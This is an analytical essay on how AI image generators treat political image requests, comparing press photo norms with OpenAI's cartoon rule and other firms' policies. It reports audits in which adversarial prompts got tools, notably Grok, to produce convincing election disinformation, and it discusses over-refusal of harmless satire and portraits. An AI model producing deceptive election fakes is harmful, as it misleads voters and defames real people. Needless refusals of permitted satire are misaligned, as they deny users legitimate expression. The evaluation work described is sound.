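Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four video tests showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents. That test was part of the later of the two video experiments, in November 2022, when more people had heard of deepfakes. Growing familiarity with fakes may explain the gain, but the experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when voters may have been readier to rally to their side.

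These experiments show that politicians can benefit from lying about evidence, but they are weak support for restricting what assistants make. Schiff and colleagues didn't test still photographs. They varied the politician's response but not how many fakes people had seen, so they can't show that more fakes would make the lie work better. In one experiment, calling the story misinformation worked better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 advantage over a plain denial could easily have been chance. Politicians denied things successfully long before image generators existed. A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim also removed the gain in the one experiment that included it.

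If fakes do increase the liar's dividend, labels won't do much to stop it. People who see a realistic picture of police beating a protester, even a clearly labelled one, still learn that such pictures are easy to make, and a minister can use that knowledge to dismiss a genuine picture as fake. They wouldn't learn this from a cartoon. The liar's dividend is therefore a reason to prefer the Washington Post's rule, that a picture shouldn't need a caption to show that it is unreal, over Hearst's rule that a label is enough. This reason is stronger when companies adopt a rule together, because one company's restraint will hardly change what the public knows about fakes if people can get the same picture from another generator.

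### Were photographs ever trusted for their realism?

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini has misunderstood why recordings deserve trust. People who read a thermometer rely on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even if they never think about them. In his view, people who look at a news photograph similarly rely on a practice with rules for taking, editing and presenting pictures, and penalties for breaking them. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who noticed that digital editing had not been a catastrophe for photography and explained that in work where accuracy matters, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished".

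The history he gives makes it hard to believe that realism alone ever earned this trust. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of members of the defeated Paris Commune, and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's crimes. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s and 1890s. This changed because journalists who wanted a reputation for facts turned "faker" into an insult, which news photographers then used against colleagues who manipulated pictures. The New York Evening Graphic was still printing invented scenes in the 1920s, but by then doing so broke a professional norm.

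Brian Walski's dismissal by the Los Angeles Times fits this account well. Photoshop had made his composite easy, and the risk of losing their jobs kept most of his colleagues from making one. In the bribe example, a voter who knows that the picture came from an agency with a record of punishing fakers can still put the chance of a fake at 0.1 percent, even if it has reached 5 percent elsewhere. But professional norms protect viewers only when the people who present the pictures are bound by them, and neither the White House nor most anonymous users of an assistant fit that description.

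If Habgood-Coote is right, an assistant should protect viewers' ability to rely on pictures presented as records, and it needn't treat every photorealistic picture as a threat. A realistic still from an invented political thriller doesn't damage that ability as long as viewers know it's fiction. A drawing can damage it, because some drawings are records too. Habgood-Coote mentions archaeologists' drawings of artefacts and ornithologists' drawings of birds, and courtroom sketches are a familiar example from the news. If a user asks for a photograph of the governor at a trial that never happened, and the assistant returns a convincing courtroom sketch instead, it has still produced a false report.

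Under his argument, the companies aren't excused either, because the people who design and run a technology are partly responsible for how others come to rely on it. He points out that until the 1980s, manufacturers set up colour film to reproduce white skin accurately, so dark-skinned people's faces could disappear into shadow even in unretouched photographs. He also suggests that removing tools for making deepfakes might do more good, at less cost, than building detectors. He argued in 2023 that convincing deepfakes took large sets of images, technical knowledge and often a skilled impersonator, but this is no longer true of the still pictures that assistants make.

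The press has a duty to keep news photographs accurate because they serve as records of events. An image generator doesn't record anything, so the company behind it has no duty to make its images accurate, but it must make sure that nobody can pass them off as real photographs.

### Where an assistant differs from an editor

An editor writes the caption and sees it beside the picture before publication. When an assistant gives a user an image file, any explanation it gave stays in the conversation. The user can post the picture with a false caption or none, and the assistant's company will rarely find out. Hearst's rule suits a publisher that controls the space around its pictures. An assistant does not control that space, so it needs a stricter rule for believable political pictures, and whatever shows that they are invented has to be inside the image.

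Editors also know what a picture is for, because they can ask the art director, read the article and choose the page. An assistant has only the user's word, and any user can claim that a fake arrest photograph is for a class on propaganda. Occasionally people state a harmful purpose openly. Rini reproduces a 2018 Reddit request for a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, whom the writer accused of having gay people killed. "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done," the writer explained. Nobody seems to have made the video. An assistant could turn down such a request, but most people who want to do harm will not mention their purpose.

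This difference calls for a different test more than a uniformly stricter one. Tom Wheeler's test for editors depends on what viewers will expect of a picture where it appears, so an assistant that doesn't know where that will be can't use it. The assistant can instead consider what harm the picture could do if the user is dishonest, and how much an honest user would lose by getting a drawing. A stated purpose should count for more when the possible harm is small. The Kadyrov request also shows why an assistant shouldn't rely on realism alone. Its writer was counting on humiliation, which didn't require deceiving anyone.

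A newspaper promises strangers every day that its photographs are real, so a single fake makes the rest less credible. The argument for a looser rule for assistants is that many people who want a political picture make no such promise. If someone sends her brother a realistic picture of the governor losing a fight with a goose, he knows she is joking. People have long made joke photographs, such as the trick postcards Habgood-Coote mentions of a hunter in Iowa shooting rabbits the size of elephants, which probably fooled nobody. Holding every private joke to a newspaper's standard would protect very little. But private pictures get forwarded, and the brother's friends may not know the joke. This matters little if the picture shows a goose fight, but it matters a great deal if it believably shows the governor taking cash. The looser rule should therefore cover pictures that would do little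 harm if they spread.

Freedom of expression supports the same conclusion. The Washington Post may reject a realistic collage because it is tasteless or dull, since the paper is deciding what to publish under its own name. An assistant's maker, however, limits what somebody else can express when the assistant refuses a request. The user can still draw the picture or find another tool, but the refusal applies to every user with the same idea. The company therefore has less right than an editor to enforce its taste, and more reason to treat political parties alike. A rule about believability makes equal treatment harder, because a reviewer who already thinks one governor is corrupt may find a fake bribe more believable, and so more dangerous, than the same scene with a governor she admires. Restyling the image usually restricts the user less than refusal because it preserves the picture's point,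 though a satirist whose joke depends on a deadpan photographic look loses something.

At a larger scale, both wrongly making images and wrongly refusing them do more harm. If only one in a million of the 4 billion images that OpenAI's tools make each week were a political fake meant to pass as real, there would be 4,000 a week, far more than any art department could produce. Rini fears that when people meet enough conflicting fakes, they stop trying to work out which sources to believe. Wrongful refusals multiply in the same way, so scale alone doesn't justify refusing more.

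An assistant needs a rule about series of related requests, which picture desks have had little need for. Two videos from different angles were strong evidence against Lewandowski because nobody could have faked both overnight. In a few minutes, an image generator can produce five views of an arrest that never happened, and each may pass a filter that checks one picture at a time.

### Editor, darkroom, picture agency or illustrator?

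These differences make the editor a poor model for an assistant. An editor is responsible for whether a picture is true, fair and worth the reader's time. Time's editors, for example, should have checked whether the crying girl on their cover had really been taken from her mother. An AI company with the same duty would have to fact-check the opinions of millions of strangers before its assistant drew anything for them. Few users would want that, and the company could not do it well.

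A darkroom is a better comparison when the user brings a photograph. The customer owns the picture, and the technician's job is to print it well without asking what it is for. An assistant that lightens a governor's face is doing the same job and has no more need to be suspicious than the technician did. But the history of colour film shows that the technician still has to make sure standard settings don't distort people's faces. An assistant that adds supporters at the user's request is doing what Appert did, and the darkroom comparison doesn't justify that. The comparison also doesn't apply to pictures made from text alone, because the user brings no photograph.

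Like assistants, picture agencies leave it to others to present their pictures. An agency must send out pictures that are safe to use without supervision, attach information about their origin, and correct its mistakes. Reuters could withdraw Adnan Hajj's photographs because it knew who its customers were. An assistant's maker can't recall a picture that a user has already passed on, so it has to take more care before delivery. Reuters also vouches to its customers that an event happened, while an assistant can tell users only that it made the picture.

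An assistant that makes pictures from text requests is most like a hired illustrator. She works to a client's brief, and the opinion in the picture is mainly the client's. She needn't agree with it or think it fair, which gives an assistant good reason to draw political pictures for all sides. But she is responsible for choices the client never mentioned, such as adding a sneer or darkening a face, and an assistant also makes choices of its own when it rewrites a prompt. The illustrator also shouldn't make a forgery when she can see that it is one.

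The comparison fails in one respect, because an illustrator normally knows her client and can ask where the picture will run. An assistant takes requests from people it can't identify and has no control over where the pictures go. It can still depict the governor on his sinking ocean liner with little risk, but it would be careless to produce a convincing fake photograph of him taking a bribe, even with a label.

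## What do assistants do now with political image requests?

In 2024 the main AI companies decided most requests for political pictures based on who would appear in them. An assistant would usually refuse to draw a named candidate, however silly the scene, but might well draw ballots in a rubbish bin, because nobody famous was in the picture. OpenAI has since largely reversed this approach. ChatGPT now draws politicians, and since October 2026 it has answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons.

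### Refusing candidates by name

During the 2024 American presidential campaign, OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, declined requests for images of named public figures. Midjourney, a rival generator, began blocking prompts about Joe Biden and Donald Trump that March. In February, Google had stopped Gemini from generating any images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. When Google restored the feature for some users in August, it still ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals.

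OpenAI says it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the people on the two major-party tickets in the month before the election, or about 8,000 a day. Greene et al. (2025) cite this figure in their study of how image generators moderated political requests. It is a poor measure of how much deception the company prevented, because a request for Trump on a unicorn and a request for a convincing picture of his arrest would each have added one to the total.

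Refusing requests based on who they depict is easy to automate, because software can look for a name without deciding whether a scene is believable. It also lets a company treat both parties' candidates identically. But the rule blocks harmless satire too, such as the magazine art director's request for an image of her governor on a sinking ocean liner.

OpenAI sometimes changed requests for political images instead of openly refusing them. Greene et al. tracked how often three platforms blocked or rewrote prompts over time, and how often they agreed on what to block. Stability AI appeared to rely on blocking. OpenAI blocked some prompts, but it also removed elected officials' names from others before passing them to DALL-E 3. Someone who asked for a particular senator at a lectern could therefore get a picture of someone else.

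Removing the name protects the senator but doesn't change the scene. If a user asked for an image of the senator feeding ballots into a shredder, the rewritten prompt would still describe somebody doing that, and the result could still pass as a photograph of election fraud.

A test from March 2024 found this weakness in practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, wrote 40 prompts and tried them on ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reports that the tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. Midjourney did worst, at 65 percent, according to the full report (CCDH, 2024). If every tool received every prompt once, Midjourney failed in 26 of its 40 runs, and the other three failed in about 40 of their 120 combined, or one in three.

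Prompts about voting caused most of the problems. All four tools were vulnerable to them, while only some were vulnerable to prompts about candidates. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every request for a candidate, 21st Century Chronicle reported. Their rule about people didn't stop a fake picture of discarded ballots, because the picture needed no candidate. All the tools except DreamStudio also had specific policies against election disinformation. Those policies were the right rule for fraud scenes, but the companies didn't enforce them well.

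Grok, the assistant on the social media platform X, had few restrictions on the images it could make when it gained an image generator in August 2024. Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) describes pictures that appeared to show people stuffing ballot drop boxes, and others of Trump and Kamala Harris holding firearms. When asked for a picture of the current president, Grok produced what looked like Trump, though Biden was in office. The pictures had garbled text and unnatural lighting, which could help a careful viewer recognize them as AI-generated.

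In an earlier test, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, gave image generators 20 prompts drawn from its own database of provably false stories. Grok made a picture that could support the story for 16 of them, Midjourney for 9 and DALL-E for 2. With so few prompts, DALL-E's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 32 percent, even if the prompts were a random selection of false stories. But the difference between Grok and DALL-E is too large to be due to chance.

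### Public figures return in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into its GPT-4o model and stopped blocking images of adult public figures. Anyone who didn't want to be depicted could opt out. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, said OpenAI was moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing particular harms. She said it also didn't want to decide who was important enough to need protection. Google loosened its rules on public figures in the same year.

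Jang's second reason raises a real difficulty because no list of protected people can include everyone. A county election clerk is far less likely to be listed than a senator, but a fake picture could do her more damage, since few voters know what she looks like or how she normally behaves, and she has no press office to issue a denial.

The opt-out, however, puts the burden on the people depicted. A politician who opts out blocks satire as well as forgeries, so assistants go back to refusing all images of anyone who opts out, as they did before.

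That October, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested six generators with fifteen public figures. CJR published the results in an article on Andrew Cuomo's AI advertisement, and the second half of the headline, "You Can Too", summarizes them.

When a company lets its assistant draw politicians, a filter for names can't distinguish a request for a governor at a lectern from one for the same governor pocketing an envelope of cash. The software has to assess what the picture would show and how someone might use it.

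### OpenAI's cartoon rule

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, OpenAI announced that it now applied "image stylization" to requests for images "depicting election interference or that may discourage voting". The user receives an illustration, which the company also calls "cartoonified", instead of a photorealistic picture.

Whether an image falls into the first of these categories depends on what it shows, such as a man breaking open a ballot box, whoever he is. The second category depends on how viewers might react, which is harder to judge. A picture of armed men outside a polling place might well keep people at home. A picture of a queue of voters stretching around three blocks might too, but a campaigner could want it to shame officials into opening more polling places. Because the rule uses the word "may", an assistant that follows it closely would probably turn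 both pictures into cartoons.

OpenAI says it wants to reduce the risk that "an imagined scene is mistaken for documentary evidence", while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, told CNET that the problem with deepfakes is deception, and that the company wants to lower a picture's value as evidence without stopping people from commenting on society. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT usa i cartoon per limitare i deepfake AI sulle elezioni* quotes his remarks in Italian.

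The table applies the wording of the old and new rules to five requests for photorealistic pictures.

| Scene | Refusing public figures by name, 2024 | OpenAI's cartoon rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The governor on a sinking ocean liner | Refuse | Not covered |
| The governor taking a cash bribe | Refuse | Not covered |
| The governor tearing up ballots | Refuse | Cartoon |
| An unnamed poll worker tearing up ballots | Not covered | Cartoon |
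| Armed men outside a polling place | Not covered | Cartoon |

The two rules protect almost none of the same things. The new one allows the ocean liner image, which is a clear gain for satire, and blocks the anonymous fraud scenes that got through in 2024. But the bribe image, a believable false record of a real person committing a crime, was certain to be refused under the old rule, and the cartoon rule doesn't address that scene.

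Other rules may still prohibit such a picture. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using people's photorealistic likeness without their consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic. A convincing picture of a governor taking a bribe seems to break that rule. But a general policy on likenesses is less clear guidance than an instruction to draw a cartoon, because the assistant has to decide which pictures of politicians would confuse people.

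OpenAI still prohibits election interference, demobilization (discouraging people from voting) and deceiving people about the AI origin of a picture. In its announcement, the company specifies that the bans on interference and demobilization also apply to cartoons. For example, a cartoon donkey that gives voters the wrong election date would mislead them as well as a photograph would, and its style would not excuse it.

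So the assistant restyles a picture that may discourage voting when somebody requests it, and the company prohibits using the picture to discourage voting. These rules are consistent, but the company can apply only the first with confidence before delivery. It learns about use later, if at all, by looking for patterns of abuse across accounts, which it can then restrict or close. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that OpenAI caught an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters, but legitimate outlets had already published the stories.

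OpenAI also separates individual expression from campaigning. It does not run political advertisements, and it bans the use of its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use the products for tasks such as internal briefings, translation and compliance paperwork. The announcement sets no number at which messaging becomes scaled. OpenAI would presumably let a volunteer make one poster for her own window but not let a committee make 500 versions of an attack picture for 500 districts, and it has to use its judgement for cases in between.

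The scope of the cartoon rule is also uncertain. When Punto Informatico tested it in late October, ChatGPT drew cartoons of voting problems for a user in Italy, where no election was imminent. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have confined the rule to American users. The cartoon style did not appear in every attempt. The outlet also wondered whether OpenAI would keep the rule after the autumn elections, and the announcement gives no end date.

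### What the other companies' rules cover

Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids people to use its tools to deceive others by promoting misleading claims about government or democratic processes. It allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Unlike OpenAI's cartoon rule, which depends on the picture, this policy depends on the user's purpose. A teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda and a person planning to spread propaganda could ask for the same scene. Google's policy would treat them differently, but only if Gemini could tell which user had which purpose.

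Midjourney's guidelines had a similar basis by 2024. They barred users from making pictures for political campaigns or to try to influence an election. Read literally, that covers an honest, flattering poster as well as a forgery. The rule is stricter than any newspaper's rule on photo illustrations, and far harder to enforce, because an image generator has access to the poster but not to how it will be used.

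xAI, the company behind Grok, has been the most permissive about elections. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Grok during their 2026 tests to help with deceptive election material. By Ahmed's account it replied, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Lawrence Norden, the centre's vice president for elections and government, traced this to the standing instructions that xAI publishes for Grok. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, he said that the list of forbidden activities included things like building a nuclear bomb, but not election disinformation. In later runs Grok no longer gave this justification, but it still complied.

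As EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) describes it, Meta's election plan of February 2026 mainly covers what people post on its platforms. Meta looks for industry signals such as C2PA data, labels the AI-generated material it detects, and relies on users to add notes to misleading posts. Meta applies these labels after someone has made and shared a picture, so they don't determine whether Meta AI, the company's assistant, should generate it.

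Anthropic avoids most of the problem because it offers no image model. Its assistant, Claude, can write code for a chart or a simple drawing but can't produce a photorealistic picture of a governor.

In February 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI were among 20 companies that agreed to keep deceptive AI content from interfering with that year's elections. Midjourney was not among the first signatories. Norden told Hendrix that, as far as he could tell, the website with the agreement had disappeared, and that he knew of no recent reporting on how the companies were doing. He thinks a changed political climate has let many of them avoid being held to their commitments. Each company now mostly sets its own rules, so a user who dislikes one assistant's answer can try another.

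### Two rounds of tests by the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center tested the leading assistants between February and August 2026. The researchers first posed as people inclined to believe false claims about things like rigged machines and mass voter fraud, and put those claims to six chatbots. All six rejected every claim, even under pressure, but half of the responses contained a factual error or a bad citation.

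The team wanted 100 prompts for images and other media that would seem to support the most common false claims. Norden said that most of the chatbots declined to write them on the grounds that this would spread disinformation, but that Grok wrote them all. When the researchers gave the prompts to a range of AI tools, every tool made some convincing fakes. Ahmed's examples include an invented raid on people who were registering voters, a fake government memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions, and someone stuffing a drop box with mail ballots.

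Norden's summary, that each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, isn't precise enough to rank the tools. The prompts came from people trying to make the tools fail, so the results also can't show how often an ordinary user would get such pictures.

The same products will argue against a conspiracy theory and then illustrate it, probably because a picture request often contains no claim to dispute. A chatbot can rebut the claim that mail voting is rigged, but a request for a picture of someone putting several ballots into a drop box contains no false statement. In some American states, it is even legal to return ballots for other people. The false claim comes in the caption, which somebody writes after the assistant has made the picture. This favours OpenAI's approach, because restyling doesn't require the assistant to find a false statement in the request.

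Norden was also surprised that the tools often made the fakes more believable by adding details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials. A user is responsible for asking for a fake memo, but a company can't blame the user for a seal that its tool added unasked.

Some apparent safeguards were weak. Ahmed describes tools that drew most of a deceptive scene but quietly left out the incriminating detail, which was easy to add back. OpenAI's senators without names in 2024 were a similar change. A cartoon is probably a stronger safeguard because the whole picture looks unreal, not just one object. One mode of ChatGPT insisted on marking a document as fictional, but a faster mode did not.

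In October the centre ran its image tests again on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round, but now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. The gap between its modes had also closed. When asked for the fake government memo, the fast version drew a cartoon of one and the slower version refused.

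The memo tests the cartoon rule because it isn't a photograph. Press codes on photo illustration barely cover forged letterheads, but readers take an official document as a record, much as they do a photograph. Drawing the memo as a cartoon removes its authority as a record. OpenAI has therefore extended the reasoning behind the press line to documents, which is further than the press needed to take it.

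According to Ahmed, two other products had made convincing fakes easier to create. Meta AI accepted a request it had refused in April, for a picture of a fake executive order on mail voting, although it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures no longer had the visible watermark they had in the spring, though an invisible one remained, and EconoTimes adds that they looked more realistic. These changes would have made Gemini's fakes more useful to a forger, but they don't show that it had started to accept requests it used to refuse. The remaining generators changed little.

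Gemini isn't always lenient, either. In Pearl's test the same month, it refused to make the ballot-dumping scene that ChatGPT drew as a cartoon. Neither response would have been much use to someone hoping to pass the picture off as real. That was a single prompt, and assistants can answer similar requests differently, so the evidence doesn't show that either product is stricter overall.

### Does NewsGuard's result contradict the Brennan Center's?

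NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) appeared within a week of the Brennan Center's finding that ChatGPT was the one product that had improved. According to its headline, OpenAI's new generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. The two findings seem to conflict if one reads only the headlines.

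Both findings can be true, because the two audits made different requests, and OpenAI's cartoon rule may cover only the Brennan Center's. The Brennan Center's retest got cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud, which the rule explicitly covers. NewsGuard asked for false and disparaging pictures of candidates. A fake picture of a candidate drunk at a school prize-giving doesn't depict election interference and could hardly be said to discourage voting, so the rule doesn't require ChatGPT to turn it into a cartoon.

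NewsGuard last updated the French version of its report on 28 October, eight days after OpenAI announced the rule, so it may have run some or all of its tests before restyling began. If it did, the 80 percent figure is no evidence about how well restyling works. If the tests came afterwards, they suggest that the rule leaves false pictures of candidates largely untouched, as one would expect from its wording. Either way, the result does not undermine the Brennan Center's finding about fraud scenes.

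The two organisations may also count cartoons differently. Ahmed treats a cartoon as a success because it is no longer a realistic fake. An auditor who asks only whether the assistant illustrated a false story would count the same cartoon as a failure. Neither choice is wrong, but the first measures the harm of false evidence, while the second measures the harm of spreading a false story in any form.

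An assistant's overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests tested. Suppose ChatGPT turns every fraud scene into a cartoon but makes a realistic fake for 80 percent of candidate scenes. An auditor who requests 90 fraud scenes and 10 candidate scenes, and counts only realistic fakes as failures, would report 8 failures in 100. With 10 fraud scenes and 90 candidate scenes, the auditor would report 72 for the same product.

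OpenAI's figures are even further from NewsGuard's. In the company's test of Images 2.5, only 0.35 percent of political prompts produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The prompts were different, and the version of the generator may have been too, but OpenAI's definition of "unsafe" probably explains a good part of the gap. Its graders look for pictures that break the company's policy. If they considered most disparaging pictures of politicians acceptable, a fake that NewsGuard counted as a failure could count as a success in OpenAI's results.

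In NewsGuard's earlier test, DALL-E complied with 2 of 20 prompts, which makes the new figure more striking. The two tests used different prompts, so they don't show that OpenAI's failure rate rose eightfold. But one would expect a large rise after a company stops refusing to depict public figures. Many false political stories are about a particular person, and in 2024 naming that person was often enough to get a request refused.

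## Which requests should an assistant refuse, restyle or fulfil?

An assistant that followed the press rules would give the same answer to most users who asked for a realistic political picture, whether they were forgers, history teachers or candidates who wanted a better portrait. The rules cover how a picture must look and what label it needs, while editors judge how much damage it could do. Other rules depend on who appears in the picture, what it is about, or what might happen if somebody believed it.

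### Three press rules and eight requests

Each press rule needs some adapting, because an assistant hands over a file and has no page to print it on.

- Hearst's rule, that a label is enough, becomes: make whatever the user asks for, and put a visible label on anything that looks like a photograph.
- Orlando's rule, that an invention must be obvious and labelled, becomes: make only pictures that nobody could take for a record, and label them as well.
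- The Washington Post's rule, that a picture shouldn't need a caption to show that it is unreal, becomes: make only pictures that nobody could take for a record, with or without a label.

Orlando asked for "an element of the absurd" because its rule covered pictures made partly from photographs. An assistant can also serve that purpose by drawing the scene. So when a user asks for a realistic image, an assistant following either of the two stricter rules will usually restyle it.

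Suppose eight users make these requests:

1. A drawing of the president as a king.
2. A realistic picture of police arresting a named candidate for governor.
3. A realistic picture of a poll worker feeding ballots into a shredder.
4. The same shredder scene, which the user says is for training election workers.
5. A realistic picture of an enormous crowd at a rally that the candidate never held.
6. A real news photograph of the candidate, with a bystander removed.
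7. A realistic reconstruction of a private meeting between two ministers in 1962, where nobody had a camera.
8. A realistic portrait for the candidate's own leaflet, showing her outside the state capitol in flattering light. She has never posed there.

| Request | Hearst | Orlando | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| President as a king | Fulfil | Fulfil, label | Fulfil |
| Candidate arrested | Fulfil, label | Restyle, label | Restyle |
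| Ballots shredded | Fulfil, label | Restyle, label | Restyle |
| Ballots shredded, for training | Fulfil, label | Restyle, label | Restyle |
| Crowd at an invented rally | Fulfil, label | Restyle, label | Restyle |
| Bystander removed | Fulfil, label | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meeting in 1962 | Fulfil, label | Restyle, label | Restyle |
| Candidate's own portrait | Fulfil, label | Restyle, label | Restyle |

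Hearst's rule never leads to a refusal, and the other two rules differ only over the label. All three allow the drawing of a president as a king, because it isn't meant to be taken literally.

Hearst's rule works least well for the arrest image. Fortune (2023) described fake photographs of New York police officers arresting Donald Trump, which appeared while a real prosecution there was in the news. Viewers who already expect an arrest have little reason to doubt a picture of one, and anyone can crop off a label. A cartoon would still let the user say that the candidate belongs in jail.

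The picture of the invented crowd implies that many people support the candidate, and viewers can't judge whether that's true by asking whether the scene is absurd. It still looks more innocent, since nobody in it commits a crime or looks foolish. Some users would have honest reasons to want it, such as an events company that needs to show a client how a full arena would look, and only Hearst's rule would allow a realistic mock-up.

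Removing a bystander is a different problem because the user starts with a real photograph. A cartoon wouldn't help someone who wants a tidier photograph, so following the stricter rules would in effect mean refusing. The Washington Post's policy, in the Consumer Reports collection, forbids removing even "a hand or tree limb in an inopportune position". Hearst's rule, read literally, allows the edit if it is labelled.

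A newspaper has good reason to be that strict, but a volunteer who wants a stranger removed from her souvenir picture with the candidate has made no promise to readers. The assistant could offer to crop the picture or visibly blur the stranger's face. If the user plans to publish the picture as news, or if the stranger is an official whose presence matters, the assistant should be as strict as the Post.

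The press also disagrees about reconstructions like the 1962 meeting. The 1996 code of the Society of Professional Journalists allowed labelled re-enactments if they were necessary to tell a story, while the Tampa Tribune didn't re-enact news events for photographs. A realistic picture of the ministers could easily end up in search results as a photograph of them. That risk is smaller for a picture of the 1790 dinner where, by Thomas Jefferson's account, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison bargained over the site of the American capital. Photography didn't exist yet, so an informed viewer can tell from the date alone that the picture is invented.

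The stricter press rules make the least sense for the candidate who wants a portrait. Newspapers let people pose for portraits, and readers of a campaign leaflet expect flattery. But no camera recorded her outside the capitol, so an assistant following Orlando's or the Post's rules would give her a cartoon of herself. She has agreed to the picture, and a viewer who believes it will be wrong only about where she once stood. If she asked to be shown comforting patients in a hospital she had never visited, the picture would be closer to the invented rally.

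### Refusing by person or by topic

Six of the eight requests get the same three verdicts, even though the arrest image could swing an election and the portrait is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The rival rules group the requests differently. In the next table, "by topic" means refusing scenes of election fraud.

| Request | By person | By topic | By likely deception and harm | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
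| President as a king | Refuse | Fulfil | Fulfil | Fulfil |
| Candidate arrested | Refuse | Fulfil | Restyle | Fulfil |
| Ballots shredded | Fulfil | Refuse | Restyle | Fulfil |
| Ballots shredded, for training | Fulfil | Refuse | Restyle, unless the user can prove the purpose | Fulfil |
| Crowd at an invented rally | Fulfil if the candidate isn't shown | Fulfil | Restyle | Fulfil |
| Bystander removed | Refuse | Fulfil | Depends on the bystander | Fulfil |
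| Meeting in 1962 | Refuse | Fulfil | Restyle | Fulfil |
| Candidate's own portrait | Refuse | Fulfil | Fulfil | Fulfil |

Refusing requests based on who is pictured, as OpenAI did in 2024, gives the wrong answer for both the king and the shredder. Companies also have to enforce their rules. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that when his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, tested generators before the 2024 European elections, two of the largest providers weren't following safeguards they had recently announced.

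Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) also found erratic enforcement during the 2024 American campaign. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, they sent 400 prompts about eight politicians to three platforms every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17 percent of them and removed the names from nearly all the others. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its block rate rose to about 64 percent. StarryAI never blocked anything.

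Refusing requests by topic would block the shredder image, but it would also block some satire. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT Plus wouldn't draw people stuffing a ballot drop box because the image might be taken as "promoting or depicting election fraud or illegal activities". The word "depicting" makes this broad enough to cover a cartoonist mocking false stories about stuffed drop boxes, since she would have to depict one. OpenAI's current rule also selects requests by topic, but the assistant responds with a cartoon instead of refusing, so she could still make her point.

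Judging requests by likely deception and harm is the only rival approach under which the assistant would make the candidate's portrait but refuse the realistic image of an arrest. Its weakness is that a person or a program must predict what strangers will believe. Automated decisions can be inconsistent even on simpler questions. In the 2024 study, when OpenAI blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a paraphrase only 25 percent of the time.

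### Joanne Jang's case for the user

The last rival position is to leave the choice to the user unless serious harm is likely. Joanne Jang argued for something close to this in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* in March 2025, when OpenAI loosened its rules on public figures. She wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people are allowed to create.

Her first reason is that the employees don't know enough. After each launch, users found uses that nobody at the company had imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight. She also thinks that employees weigh risks badly. They can easily imagine a harmful picture, but a good joke seems trivial to them, and nobody counts the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents. So they ask each other whether the world needs better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt people. Jang considers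 that question unfair because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case.

Refusals can also be insulting. Jang reports that an earlier model refused requests to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier, which implied that looking Asian or being heavy was offensive. An assistant that won't draw a poll worker holding ballots could similarly imply that the job is suspicious.

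Willison (2025), an independent software developer, picked out the line about arbiters as the one that resonated with him. The line is persuasive on matters of taste, because OpenAI's staff have no special ability to judge whether a president deserves a crown. A user who asks for a picture of a president wearing one should get it.

The argument is weaker for the fake arrest, because the voters who see it and the candidate it shows had no part in the choice. Jang's own policy allows for this. Besides the opt-out, it includes stricter limits for anyone under 18 and work on refusing harmful uses of hate symbols. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide what counts as harm, so she is arguing for giving users the benefit of the doubt.

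The opt-out is a poor substitute for that judgement. In UTS (2025), an April commentary from an Australian university, the writer noted a large number of generated images of public figures and thought politicians had either chosen not to opt out or didn't know they could. A reader of Jang's post asked her about opt-outs for people who aren't public figures.

Competition gives a company another reason to favour Jang's conclusion. The Decoder pointed out that rivals such as xAI restricted image generation less, which could push OpenAI to loosen its own restrictions. A company under such pressure may accept her argument too readily, though the pressure doesn't make the argument wrong.

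### What the Model Spec says about political requests

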